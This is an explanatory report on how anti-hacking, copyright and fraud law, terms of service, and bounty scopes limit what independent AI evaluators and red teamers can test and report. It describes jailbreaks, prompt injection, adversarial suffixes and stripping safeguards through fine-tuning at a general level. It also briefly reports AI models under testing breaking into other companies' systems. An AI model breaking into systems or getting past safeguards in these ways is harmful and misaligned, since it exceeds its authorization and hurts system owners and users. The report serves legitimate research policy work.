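# How legal exposure and scope limits shape what independent AI evaluators can find

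## Who tests AI systems from outside, and who can permit it

Independent evaluation of AI is testing by people outside the company that developed the system. An independent evaluator can be a nonprofit, a university group, a security firm or one person with an account, and can work under contract, by invitation or without being asked. Developers also run their own tests, but outsiders have repeatedly found flaws in models already on the market. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many examples. Some attacks exploited languages with little training data. Others used a company's own fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further, to remove its safety measures undetected.

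These testers depend on access that somebody else controls. Anyone can query a search engine, but the leading AI models require an account, and users can't see what a model writes for anyone else. Longpre and colleagues point out that this gives AI developers more control over who studies their products than earlier technology companies had. Liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, also depends on authorization, which means permission to access a computer. A company that welcomes testing usually sets a scope, which is the list of systems, methods and kinds of flaw that its program allows and will act on.

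### Three groups of testers

Contracted evaluators work under a written agreement with the developer. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how much AI models can do on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June 2026. OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards) and the model's raw reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR understood informally that they were checking for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

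Contracted evaluators are not always paid. METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free usage. Its most recent evaluation on that list, of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, was also a partnership with the developer.

Invited testers come in through a program that the developer runs, usually after an application. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty for biology-related flaws into a standing private program. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those whom OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. The program pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should refuse on every question in OpenAI's test set. The scope of such programs can be very narrow. The earlier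 round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), covered one model in one product, the Codex desktop app for programmers. Developers also keep standing pools of red teamers, people who attack a system as an adversary would to find its weaknesses. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI vets the members of its network and commissions work from them at its discretion, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year.

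Unaffiliated researchers have no arrangement with the developer. They use an ordinary customer account, or they download the model if the developer has published it. METR sometimes belongs in this group. It lists a June 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen as having "no company involvement". The three groups therefore describe a tester's relation to a particular system, and the same people can be contracted evaluators one month and unaffiliated the next. Of the three groups, unaffiliated researchers are in the weakest position when testing closed models. In March 2024, several of the researchers behind the safe harbor paper wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that only a fairly small group, chosen by the companies, had legal authorization to evaluate the risks of models already in wide use.

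### The layers of an AI product

A deployed AI product seldom belongs to one company, so a researcher usually has no single "AI company" to ask for permission to test it. GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes and edits code, is one example.

| Layer | What its owner controls | In GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream model provider | The model, its training and some safeguards | Anthropic, when a customer picks a Claude model |
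| Application vendor | The product built around the model: interface, instructions, permissions | GitHub, and Microsoft for some features |
| Cloud host | The servers that run the model | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud or Anthropic itself |
| Connected tools | Data and services that the model can read or act on | Code repositories, reached for instance through GitHub's tool server |
| Users | Their own accounts and data, and the decision to approve an action | Programmers who accept or refuse a change |

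The boundaries are less clear than a table makes them look. GitHub tells customers that when they use Claude Fable 5, Anthropic retains their prompts and the model's answers to run classifiers that detect harmful use. Anthropic therefore runs one of the safeguards on GitHub's product. Although Microsoft owns GitHub, GitHub declines reports about Copilot's chat extension in Visual Studio Code, a Microsoft programming tool, and sends researchers to Microsoft. Microsoft also has a consumer assistant named Copilot, and in its *Copilot Bounty Program* it tells researchers to report flaws in the OpenAI model to OpenAI.

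Users count as a layer because vendors assign them responsibility for some outcomes. One example involves prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or operator's. If a programmer asks an AI tool to read a file containing such text, GitHub classifies the case as "shared responsibility", reasoning that the user decided to trust the content.

The live system is all these layers running together, with real users, data, tools and safeguards. A test copy is a separate version set up for testing, without real users or real consequences.

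### Each owner can permit only its own part

Each owner can authorize testing only of the layers it controls, and most of the difficulties with outside testing of AI products result from this limit.

The US Department of Justice's *A Framework for a Vulnerability Disclosure Program for Online Systems* (2017) uses cloud storage to explain the rule. A company that rents storage keeps its data on the provider's servers, possibly next to other customers' data. Unless its agreement with the provider covers this, the company may lack the authority to let outsiders probe those servers. The framework is non-binding guidance and predates today's AI products, so applying it to an upstream model provider requires a small analogy. HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug-reporting programs for other organizations, explicitly applies the same limit to AI. The standard wording it offers clients protects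 AI researchers only when they test AI systems that the client owns or controls. GitHub warns researchers that it cannot authorize work "in the name of other entities", who remain free to sue or to call the police.

Suppose an application vendor wants outsiders to attack its customer service chatbot. It can authorize testing of its own interface, its instructions to the model and the permissions it has given the bot. It needs each owner's consent to include the model provider's systems, the host's servers or the outside calendar service that the bot reads. Some owners give this consent in advance. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* lets customers of Amazon's cloud test their own infrastructure on listed services without prior approval. Otherwise, the vendor has to negotiate. CISA's *Guide to Vulnerability Reporting*, which the US cybersecurity agency wrote for election offices, suggests writing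 permission into supplier contracts and, if a supplier refuses, clearly marking its systems as out of scope.

Model providers are also limited in what testing they can permit. When OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026, it included attacks that travel through connected tools. But any testing of the connection standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), has to comply with the terms of service of any third parties involved.

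The rule establishes who can give permission, but not when a tester needs it. Someone who types an ordinary question into Copilot may send data through every layer in the table without asking anyone. When probing starts to require authorization depends on the law and the contracts.

### Flaws, programs and promises

Security researchers largely agree on what they are looking for. The Justice Department's framework defines a vulnerability, or security flaw, as a weakness in software that someone can use to access or alter data, interrupt the program, or make it do things they aren't authorized to do. A safety flaw is harmful or unintended model behavior, which can occur without unauthorized access, as when a chatbot explains to a paying customer how to make a weapon.

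Prompt injection can be classed as a security flaw or a safety flaw. GitHub will consider paying for a report only if the injection has a concrete security effect, such as exposing data from another customer's repository. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts injections that hijack a user's AI agent and make it take a harmful action or leak sensitive data, if the attack works at least half the time. The classification matters to the person who found the flaw because legal protections developed around security work. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief, found that research on AI safety had nothing comparable to the company promises, disclosure norms and Justice Department safeguards that covered security research on ordinary software.

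A disclosure policy is a company's published set of rules for reporting flaws to it. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with partners in four countries, says a policy should cover which systems researchers may examine, what testing they may do, how to report flaws, and what each side can expect afterwards. Payment is optional. A bug bounty is a program that pays outsiders for reports within its scope. The agencies also want disclosure policies to be open to the public and free of blanket non-disclosure agreements, so a private bounty like OpenAI's biology program is rather different from what they recommend.

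The Justice Department's framework mentions several ways a company can set the scope of either kind of program. It can list the systems it includes, list only those it excludes, or include every system the public can reach. Companies can also rule out methods. Many ban denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working, and social engineering, which means deceiving staff into giving away information or access.

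A safe harbor is a promise or rule that protects people who test in good faith, which roughly means testing to find or fix flaws while taking care to harm nobody. A legal safe harbor protects them from lawsuits or prosecution. In sample wording from CISA and its partners, the company promises to treat research that follows its policy as authorized and not to pursue legal action over it. Such a promise binds only the company that makes it. GitHub, for example, promises that if a third party sues a researcher who complied with its policy, it will make that compliance known, but it does not offer to defend or compensate the researcher.

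A technical safe harbor protects testers from losing their accounts and from lesser measures such as request limits. It is a separate commitment in the Knight Institute paper because a company can keep a promise not to sue and still close the account. That risk alone may discourage a researcher from testing if their other projects use the same account.

HackerOne offers one safe harbor statement for security research and another for AI research, which includes attempts to bypass a model's safety measures. It notes that adopting either statement does not change a program's scope.

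### Four ways a limit can hide a flaw

A blind spot is a class of flaws that outside testing tends to miss because of limits on who may test what. These limits can create blind spots in four ways, which call for different evidence and remedies.

A *missing test* is one that nobody runs because a rule forbids it or researchers fear that a rule might. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who start only after someone else has gone first, and others who may choose mild attacks on text over work on offensive images or on models that use tools. This caution is one form of the chilling effect, in which fear of legal consequences stops people from doing or publishing lawful and useful research. The paper's account is good evidence of how this deterrent works, but it draws on informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues, so it is poor evidence of how often researchers are deterred.

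A test hits the *wrong object* when the system tested differs from the system in use in a way that matters. Someone who breaks GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop app learns little about the same model in another vendor's chatbot, which has different instructions and filters. The railfree model that METR received is suitable for measuring what GPT-5.6 Sol can do, but not for judging the safeguards that the public encounters. Sometimes testers cannot tell which part of a system they have tested. Longpre and colleagues note that when a closed system refuses a request, the refusal may come from an input filter, the model or the user interface.

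An *unreported finding* is a flaw that a tester discovers but keeps from the company that could fix it, or from the public. Some researchers, unsure what they may publish, share results only with close contacts. A contract can also keep findings unreported. OpenAI's right to block some of METR's conclusions gave it that power, even if OpenAI did not use it. A milder restriction delays disclosure. Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop quotes it, researchers must not reveal a flaw to others without notice from the company, which says it only wants to coordinate the timing.

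A *rejected report* is one that the company receives but declines, usually because the flaw is out of scope. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, and GitHub closes reports that show only that outside text can steer Copilot's output. A rejection may just be a refusal to pay, though, and the flaw stays hidden only if nobody acts on the report. Microsoft promises to review every submission and has a separate channel for harmful content, and OpenAI moves reports between its safety and security programs.

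Fear of legal consequences can explain why a test was never run or a finding was never reported. It has much less to do with tests of the wrong object or rejected reports, since a tester with every permission can still be given the wrong object or have a report turned down by the company. These four problems also leave different evidence. A rejected report leaves correspondence, and often there is a published rule to check it against. A side-by-side comparison can reveal that a test used the wrong object. At least one person knows about an unreported finding and might tell an interviewer. A missing test leaves almost no evidence, so any estimate of how many there are has to rely on what researchers say they would otherwise have done.

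## What anti-hacking, copyright and fraud laws forbid

A person who tests an AI system without its owner's permission might break US laws against hacking, bypassing copy protection, or fraud. The size of that risk is unclear because courts have decided very little about tests of AI models. Lawyers reason from older cases about a police database, a social network and a shopping site, and they disagree about what those cases mean for AI testing.

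### The offenses in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) began in 1984 as a law about government computers and machines that held financial or national security data. In 1996 Congress extended it to any "protected computer", which now includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, recounts this history in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026). The servers behind a commercial AI model easily meet the definition of a protected computer. Four offenses in the Act, all in section 1030 of the federal criminal code, matter most to testers.

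| Offense | What the person does | What has to result |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or exceeds authorized access | The person obtains information |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sends a program, information, code or command | Damage that the person intends and has no authorization to cause |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accesses a computer without authorization | Damage that the person causes recklessly |
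| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accesses a computer without authorization | Damage and financial loss, even without recklessness |

If the Act covers a chatbot test at all, it will usually be under (a)(2), because nearly every test obtains information. A first offense is normally a misdemeanor, punishable by up to a year in prison. It becomes a felony, punishable by up to five years, if the person acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain or to further another crime or certain civil wrongs, or if the information obtained was worth more than $5,000.

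The Act does not define "without authorization", but it defines "exceeds authorized access" as using authorized access to a computer to obtain or alter information in it that the person is not entitled to obtain or alter. Roughly, someone who logs in with a stolen password accesses the computer without authorization, and a customer who logs in properly and then opens another customer's files exceeds authorized access.

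Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, so deleting a file counts as damage but copying it doesn't. A paying customer can commit the offense in (a)(5)(A), because sending a command meant to crash the service is enough. Provisions (a)(5)(B) and (a)(5)(C) apply only to people who had no authorization to be on the computer. So a researcher with a valid account whose attack accidentally makes an AI agent delete a stranger's email would probably fall outside all of the damage provisions. If the company had already closed the researcher's account and the researcher came back under another name, prosecutors could argue that the access was unauthorized. Recklessness, which means ignoring a known risk, would then be enough under (a)(5)(B), and (a)(5)(C) doesn't require even that.

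All four offenses require a deliberate act. In July 2026, news emerged that AI models being tested by OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems. Mike Masnick reported in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) that charges under the Act were generally considered unlikely, partly because no human had decided to break in. Human testers can seldom make that argument, since they write their attacks on purpose. Meaning no harm is not always a defense either. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread much further than he had planned and disabled parts of the early internet. An appeals court upheld his conviction because prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the access, not the damage.

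Victims can also sue. To sue under (a)(2), a company has to show intentional access, a lack of authorization, information obtained, a protected computer, and a loss of at least $5,000 within one year. The reasonable cost of responding to an offense counts toward that loss, so the threshold is easier to meet than it sounds. In the Amazon case, the trial judge accepted as a loss the hours Amazon's employees spent building tools to detect and block Perplexity's software. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether such costs count. The Supreme Court has said that the Act's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harms, such as corrupted files. On that view, a company that retrains its model because someone published a jailbreak might have no loss to sue over.

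State laws add to the exposure. California's equivalent of the CFAA forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission, or causing someone else to do so, and it also allows private suits. Amazon argued that the state law defines access more broadly than the CFAA, has simpler rules on permission, and does not require the defendant to obtain information. The Ninth Circuit thought Amazon might be right about the definition but reached the same result under both laws, because both depend on who accesses the computer.

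### Gates up or down

The leading case on the limits of the Act is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a license plate in a police database. He had a valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. Prosecutors said he had exceeded his authorized access. The Supreme Court disagreed, by six votes to three. Van Buren was entitled to obtain license plate records, and his improper reason for wanting one did not change that. The Court held that people exceed their authorized access only when they obtain information from areas of a computer that are off limits to them, such as files, folders or databases.

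The Court described this as a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, in which a person either can or can't enter a system or an area within it. In a footnote, it left open whether only technical barriers, such as passwords, count as gates, or whether contracts and policies can count too.

This matters for AI products because many of the limits on them exist only in writing. Suppose a company's terms forbid customers to probe its model for weaknesses, and a researcher with a working account does so. If only technical barriers count, the gate is up and the researcher has committed no offense under (a)(2). If contracts count too, the answer depends on how the term is worded. A ban on "testing for weaknesses" restricts the purpose for which customers may use their existing access, much like the police department's rule against private searches, and *Van Buren* gives no support for treating a breach of it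 as a crime. A term that bars customers from part of the system, whatever their purpose, looks more like a lowered gate. The hidden instructions that an application vendor gives its model could be one such part.

A year earlier, in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal trial court considered the case of two computer scientists who wanted to create fake employer and job-seeker accounts to test whether hiring websites discriminated. The sites' terms banned false information, so the researchers feared prosecution and sued the government on free speech grounds. Judge John Bates found that breaking such terms would not violate the CFAA, and he dismissed the case because there was nothing left to decide. Some auditors of AI systems do similar studies. But a trial court's reading doesn't bind other judges, and none of the websites had told these researchers to stay away.

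### When the user consents and the company objects

An explicit order to stay away can make access unauthorized. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power offered to show people their contacts from several social networks on one page, and Facebook users willingly gave it access to their accounts. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP addresses, but Power continued from other addresses. The appeals court said that breaching a website's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA. But *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Jones Day, summarizes the court as holding that a platform can revoke a third party's access even when users voluntarily shared their passwords, and that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter is unauthorized access.

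Amazon tried to apply that rule to an AI agent made by Perplexity, whose Comet web browser has an optional assistant that can shop for users. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September 2025 and sent a formal letter on October 31, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts*. It sued in November. In March 2026 the trial judge compared the case directly to *Power Ventures* and ordered Perplexity to stop, although she had said at the hearing that it was a close call.

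On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit canceled that order. As the court described it, the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser communicates with Amazon. Borrowing from *Van Buren*, the court took "access" to mean entering a computer system, and concluded that the user enters Amazon's system, using the assistant as a tool. It reasoned that the assistant itself could not access the system in the Act's sense, because the Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer and software is not a person.

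The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favor. In the Ninth Circuit, the rule also applies to civil suits under the CFAA. The judges worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers guilty of helping Perplexity commit a crime.

The Perplexity ruling leaves *Power Ventures* in place. The judges noted that the earlier court had assumed, without discussion, that Power accessed Facebook's computers, and had focused on authorization. In Perplexity, they ruled on access and did not address authorization. So a user's permission is still not enough, at least in the western states, if the outsider itself enters the company's system after the company has told it to stop.

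An independent evaluator's legal exposure now depends a good deal on the technical design of the study. An evaluator that logs in to volunteers' accounts from its own servers, after the company has objected, looks a lot like Power. One that gives volunteers a tool to run in their own browsers has a better argument that the volunteers do the accessing. The Ninth Circuit discussed a 2022 case even closer to this kind of research, in which a trial court declined to hold the analytics company BrandTotal liable under the CFAA for a browser extension that passively recorded what Facebook sent to consenting users. The Perplexity judges thought Comet's assistant did more than that, but they still found no access by Perplexity. This reasoning doesn't protect the user, though. As Masnick pointed out in Techdirt, someone who directs an AI agent to attack a system is still the one who accesses it.

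This area of law could still change. The Ninth Circuit decided only whether Amazon should get an order before trial, and it limited its holding to the facts before it. It left open whether a different record could show that Perplexity controls the assistant in a way that amounts to entering Amazon's servers. On September 10 the court rejected a further request from Amazon and left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and it relies on contract law instead of hacking law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit had said its decision did not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service.

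### Whether a jailbreak is hacking

None of these cases involved an attack on a model's safeguards. In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, law professor Kilovaty (2024) argued that such an attack can violate the CFAA. Kilovaty uses "prompt injection" to mean a user's attempt to get around a model's content restrictions, which this report calls a jailbreak.

Kilovaty applies the elements of (a)(2) to jailbreaking in turn. He argues that code in an AI system separates permitted content from forbidden content, so a user who knowingly bypasses it has passed a closed gate. He counts the output as information obtained from a computer, even though the model generates it on the spot. He also argues that intent can often be inferred from the attack itself, as with an adversarial suffix, a string of letters and symbols that makes a model answer a request it would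 otherwise refuse. He compares jailbreaks to SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text and gets back restricted data. Orin Kerr, a leading scholar of computer crime law, regards SQL injection as unauthorized and illegal.

In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar examine the legality of different types of prompt injection. They start from the complaint in the safe harbor paper by Longpre and colleagues that nobody knows how the CFAA applies to systems like ChatGPT. Kilovaty instead bases his argument on a feature he thinks the attacks share, which is that they bypass a restriction in code. The type matters because attacks that look similar on the screen can reach very different things.

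If a paying customer gets a chatbot to write instructions for making a drug, it is hard to describe this as entering a file, folder or database that was off limits, because the customer was allowed to use the model and the text did not exist until the model wrote it. The definition of "exceeds authorized access" also refers to information "in the computer", which fits stored data better than text composed on request. If the same customer makes the chatbot reveal another customer's messages, the comparison with SQL injection is much stronger. Extracting an application vendor's hidden instructions falls in between. They are stored information that the vendor may want to keep private, but often the only barrier is a one-sentence request that the model not repeat them.

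Indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants the text in a web page or document that someone else's AI assistant reads, is harder still. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* argues that a strict reading of *Van Buren* leaves a gap, because the attack can succeed without anyone technically exceeding their authorized access. The victim's assistant opens only what the victim may open. The Perplexity ruling could widen this gap if other courts take it to mean that an assistant's access always belongs to its user, although prosecutors could cite the judges' reservation about outside control. An attacker who meant to destroy data could also be charged under (a)(5)(A), which does not require access.

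Kilovaty's reading has some weaknesses when applied to ordinary jailbreaks. He presents the *Van Buren* test as a search for a technological gate, although the Supreme Court expressly left that point open. He also concedes a difficulty drawn from Kerr's view that bypassing code is a crime only if the code was a "real barrier" and not a "speed bump". Model safeguards often respond differently to the same request, and a safeguard that allows a request on the third try is hard to call a real barrier. Two years after he wrote, the Ninth Circuit insisted on entry and on lenity, which makes his theory harder to sustain in the western states.

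Still, researchers have reason to take his article seriously. He accepts that some manipulation of AI may be protected speech or legitimate security research, and he would reserve criminal law for a limited set of attacks, including the most severe. But nothing in his account of the elements of the crime separates a researcher from a criminal, since both bypass the safeguard on purpose and obtain the output. The adversarial suffix he uses to explain criminal intent even comes from an experiment by researchers.

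### The Justice Department's charging policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department announced that its attorneys should decline to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability in good faith. The researcher must design the work to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and must use the results primarily to promote the security or safety of the class of devices or services to which the computer belongs, or of the people who use them.

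For federal prosecutors, the same policy also settles most of what *Van Buren* left open. They should not bring an "exceeds authorized access" case just because someone broke a contract or terms of service. The department's examples of conduct that would not be enough for charges include creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, as the *Sandvig* researchers had planned to do.

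Safety research does not clearly fit the definition, because the work must concern a security flaw or vulnerability. A chatbot that encourages self-harm, or gives worse advice to people with certain names, has a safety flaw but not necessarily a security flaw. The policy mentions "security or safety" only in describing how researchers should use their results. A sympathetic prosecutor could call a failed safeguard a vulnerability. In 2024 the department's computer crime section wrote to the Copyright Office in support of protecting good-faith research into harmful AI outputs, but the letter did not amend the charging policy.

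The policy gives even security researchers only limited protection. It guides federal prosecutors, but nobody can enforce it in court, and state prosecutors and companies that want to sue can ignore it. It also covers only the CFAA, so it offers no assurance about fraud or copyright. The department can change the policy at any time, and the department's priorities depend on the administration. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, calls for prioritizing enforcement. The order can't create new crimes or broaden the definition of access, but it gives researchers whose safety testing falls in a legal gray area less reason to count on prosecutors' restraint.

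### Copyright law's ban on circumvention

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works. Software is a copyrighted work, so someone who breaks the encryption on a device to study its program can violate section 1201 without copying anything illegally. The statute has exceptions for reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing. The Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions every three years, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights.

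One of those exemptions covers good-faith security research, and the charging policy's definition of such research is based on the exemption's. The exemption works well for a device the researcher has bought, but for a program that runs on somebody else's computer, it requires authorization from that computer's owner or operator. An unaffiliated researcher testing a closed AI model in the cloud therefore still needs the company's permission.

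In the round that ended in 2024, researchers and their supporters asked for a new exemption for research on AI, meant to cover subjects well beyond security flaws, such as bias. NTIA (2024), the Commerce Department agency that the Register consults, listed the proposal as "AI Trustworthiness Research". The U.S. Copyright Office took written submissions from December 2023 to March 2024 and held three days of hearings in April, according to its *2024 Section 1201 Register's Recommendation* (2024).

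The Register recommended against the exemption. She accepted that the research was important but did not think section 1201 was the obstacle to it. The researchers mainly complained that companies closed their accounts or enforced restrictive terms. Those problems come from the companies' control over their own platforms, so an exemption would not have solved them. She also doubted that many of the researchers' methods, such as writing prompts to get around a model's safeguards, amounted to circumvention. She thought Congress and other agencies might be better placed to act. On October 28, 2024, the Library of Congress (2024) adopted final rules based on her recommendation.

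Despite this defeat, researchers who test models only by prompting them have little to fear from section 1201 if prompting a model doesn't circumvent anything. The Register's opinion that it doesn't is persuasive but not binding, so a court could disagree. People who extract a model from a device or break the encryption on its files face more risk, because their conduct is much closer to what Congress had in mind.

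In the current round, the Office announced on October 28, 2026 that it would consider new and expanded exemptions in ten classes, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The Office's summary of the notice mentions no class for AI research, but it names only the eighth class, on repairing computer programs, and describes one of the ten as a contested renewal concerning medical devices. Petitions for new exemptions were due on August 24, 2026, and supporters have until December 7 to submit their evidence. If an AI research proposal is among the other classes, its supporters will have to meet the Register's 2024 objection by showing a study that section 1201 itself prevented.

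The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair, so security researchers can expect to keep theirs. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

### False names and fraud

Researchers may still face criminal liability under anti-fraud laws, according to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025), although the narrowing of the CFAA and the copyright exemptions have encouraged a belief that they now face only civil suits. The three became interested in the problem when they planned to test commercial age verification systems by having a participant put on simple disguises and present various identity cards. Working with a legal clinic, they designed the study to avoid unauthorized access to any system, but it still involved falsified information. Anti-fraud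 law turned out to be the serious legal difficulty, partly because the plan involved government-issued documents.

Xiao and colleagues define deception in security research as a false or misleading statement by a researcher, or by a system the researcher controls, about identity, motives or another aspect of the method. The statement is made to a person or another system to get information or access, or to measure how well the deception works. This definition covers a lot of ordinary research. Auditors create accounts under invented names to see how a service treats different kinds of people, and scrapers disguise the device they use. The definition also includes false or misleading prompts to language models, as when a tester claims to be a nurse to get dosage information.

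The main federal fraud law is the wire fraud statute, which punishes schemes to obtain money or property through false statements sent over electronic communications, with up to 20 years in prison. Most research deceptions probably fall outside it, because the researcher seeks knowledge and doesn't take anyone's property. A lie told only to a chatbot also seems unlikely to cheat its owner out of money. The risk is greater if a tester invents an employer to qualify for free usage credits, since credits have a price. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that someone who obtains money or property through a material lie can be guilty of wire fraud even without intending to cause the victim a financial loss. The lack of such intent would therefore not be a sufficient defense for the tester.

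Xiao and colleagues take the problem much more seriously than an older book on phishing research, which dismissed it by arguing that researchers do not intend to benefit from their deceptions. They are especially concerned about studies of government systems and political disinformation, where the authorities may have the means and a motive to discourage the research.

The paper's evidence shows how common these methods are. Its taxonomy is based on a search of the academic literature for ten kinds of study, including red teaming, scraping and fake accounts, combined with terms such as "fraud" and "legality". This search identifies published work that a prosecutor could object to, but it can't establish that prosecutors do object. Researchers publish so many of these studies that they have plainly not been scared away from deception altogether.

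### The UK Computer Misuse Act

Researchers in Britain work under a newer and in some ways broader law. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 forbids making a computer perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the person knows the access is unauthorized. The maximum sentence is two years. Prosecutors don't have to show that the person obtained anything or caused any loss. Section 3 covers unauthorized acts committed with intent to impair a computer or with recklessness about impairing it. The Act can apply if either the tester or the target computer is in the country, so a researcher in London who attacks a model hosted in Virginia has to consider both British and American law.

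Access is unauthorized if the person neither controls access "of the kind in question" nor has consent from someone who does. British courts faced a question similar to the one in *Van Buren* in the 1990s. In *DPP v Bignell* (1997), the High Court found that two police officers had committed no offense under section 1 by obtaining vehicle records from the police computer for private purposes. Two years later, the House of Lords rejected part of that reasoning in a case about an American Express employee who had accessed accounts outside her assigned work. It held that permission to see one set of data does not extend to other data of the same type. For AI testing, this again suggests that reaching another customer's messages is far riskier than getting a model to misbehave in one's own account. But the phrase "of the kind in question" makes it easier for a company to argue that its consent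 covered only normal use.

Security professionals have complained for years that the Act makes no allowance for work in the public interest. The Home Office opened a review in 2021 and consulted on changes in 2023, but did not resolve this complaint. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defense for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities. A defense drafted in those terms would leave unclear, as the American charging policy does, whether a harmful output counts as a vulnerability.

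### How rarely these questions reach a court

Legal analysis can identify which tests are risky, but not how often anyone is sued, prosecuted or deterred. The cases above are a poor sample for estimating that. Van Buren was a police officer selling information, and Power and Perplexity were businesses in dispute with larger ones. The *Sandvig* plaintiffs were researchers, but they went to court before anyone had threatened them. No defendant in these cases was testing an AI model for safety. This could mean that companies tolerate such testing, or that a warning letter is usually enough to end it before a court rules.

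## What terms of service and testing contracts forbid

Anyone who opens an account with an AI company accepts a contract that forbids much more than anti-hacking laws do. Breaking the contract isn't necessarily a crime, but the company can respond without a prosecutor or a judge. OpenAI and Anthropic each have one set of terms for individuals, another for businesses, and a usage policy that binds both. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), for individuals, took effect in January 2026, and its *Usage policies* (2026) followed on November 20, 2026. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) date from October 2025. Its *Usage Policy* has an effective date of November 12, 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents.

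In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that Google, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney also prohibited much of the research that had uncovered flaws in their models, such as work on jailbreaks.

### Ordinary methods that the rules cover

Five kinds of clause matter most to evaluators.

| Clause | Who has it | An evaluation method it covers |
|---|---|---|
| No bypassing of safeguards | OpenAI; Anthropic, unless it has authorized the test | Sending known jailbreaks to a model to measure how often it refuses |
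| No reverse engineering | Both | Reconstructing part of a model from its answers, to learn how easily a thief could copy it |
| No automated extraction | Both, for their consumer apps | Running a script that asks the chatbot thousands of questions and saves the answers |
| Limits on accounts | Anthropic bans multiple accounts for certain purposes; both require accurate details | Posing as customers of different ages to compare how the chatbot treats them |
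| No training on outputs | OpenAI, for competing models; Anthropic, for any model it has not approved | Training a small model on a chatbot's answers so that it can grade later ones |

The ban on bypassing safeguards affects safety research most directly. Anthropic forbids users from getting around its guardrails without prior authorization, including by "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs". Its examples are jailbreaking and prompt injection, but even a plain request that the model ought to refuse might count. Anthropic's exception for authorized security research is in a different part of the policy, about breaking into computer systems, and mainly protects people who use Claude to test systems they own or have permission to test.

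OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing" as well as circumventing its safeguards. An earlier version of its policy, *Usage policies* (2025), also used that phrase, and neither version defines it. It could mean testing OpenAI's models uninvited, using them to test someone else's system uninvited, or both.

The November 2026 version added a sentence that allows customers to use OpenAI's models for "model evaluation and benchmarking", among other things. This probably doesn't override the ban on unsolicited safety testing, because the sentence is in the section on training other models and applies "within these boundaries", which most naturally means the limits on training. A benchmark of mathematical ability is clearly fine, but researchers have to guess which rule applies to a benchmark of how often the model helps people build weapons, since it is both an evaluation and an unsolicited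 safety test.

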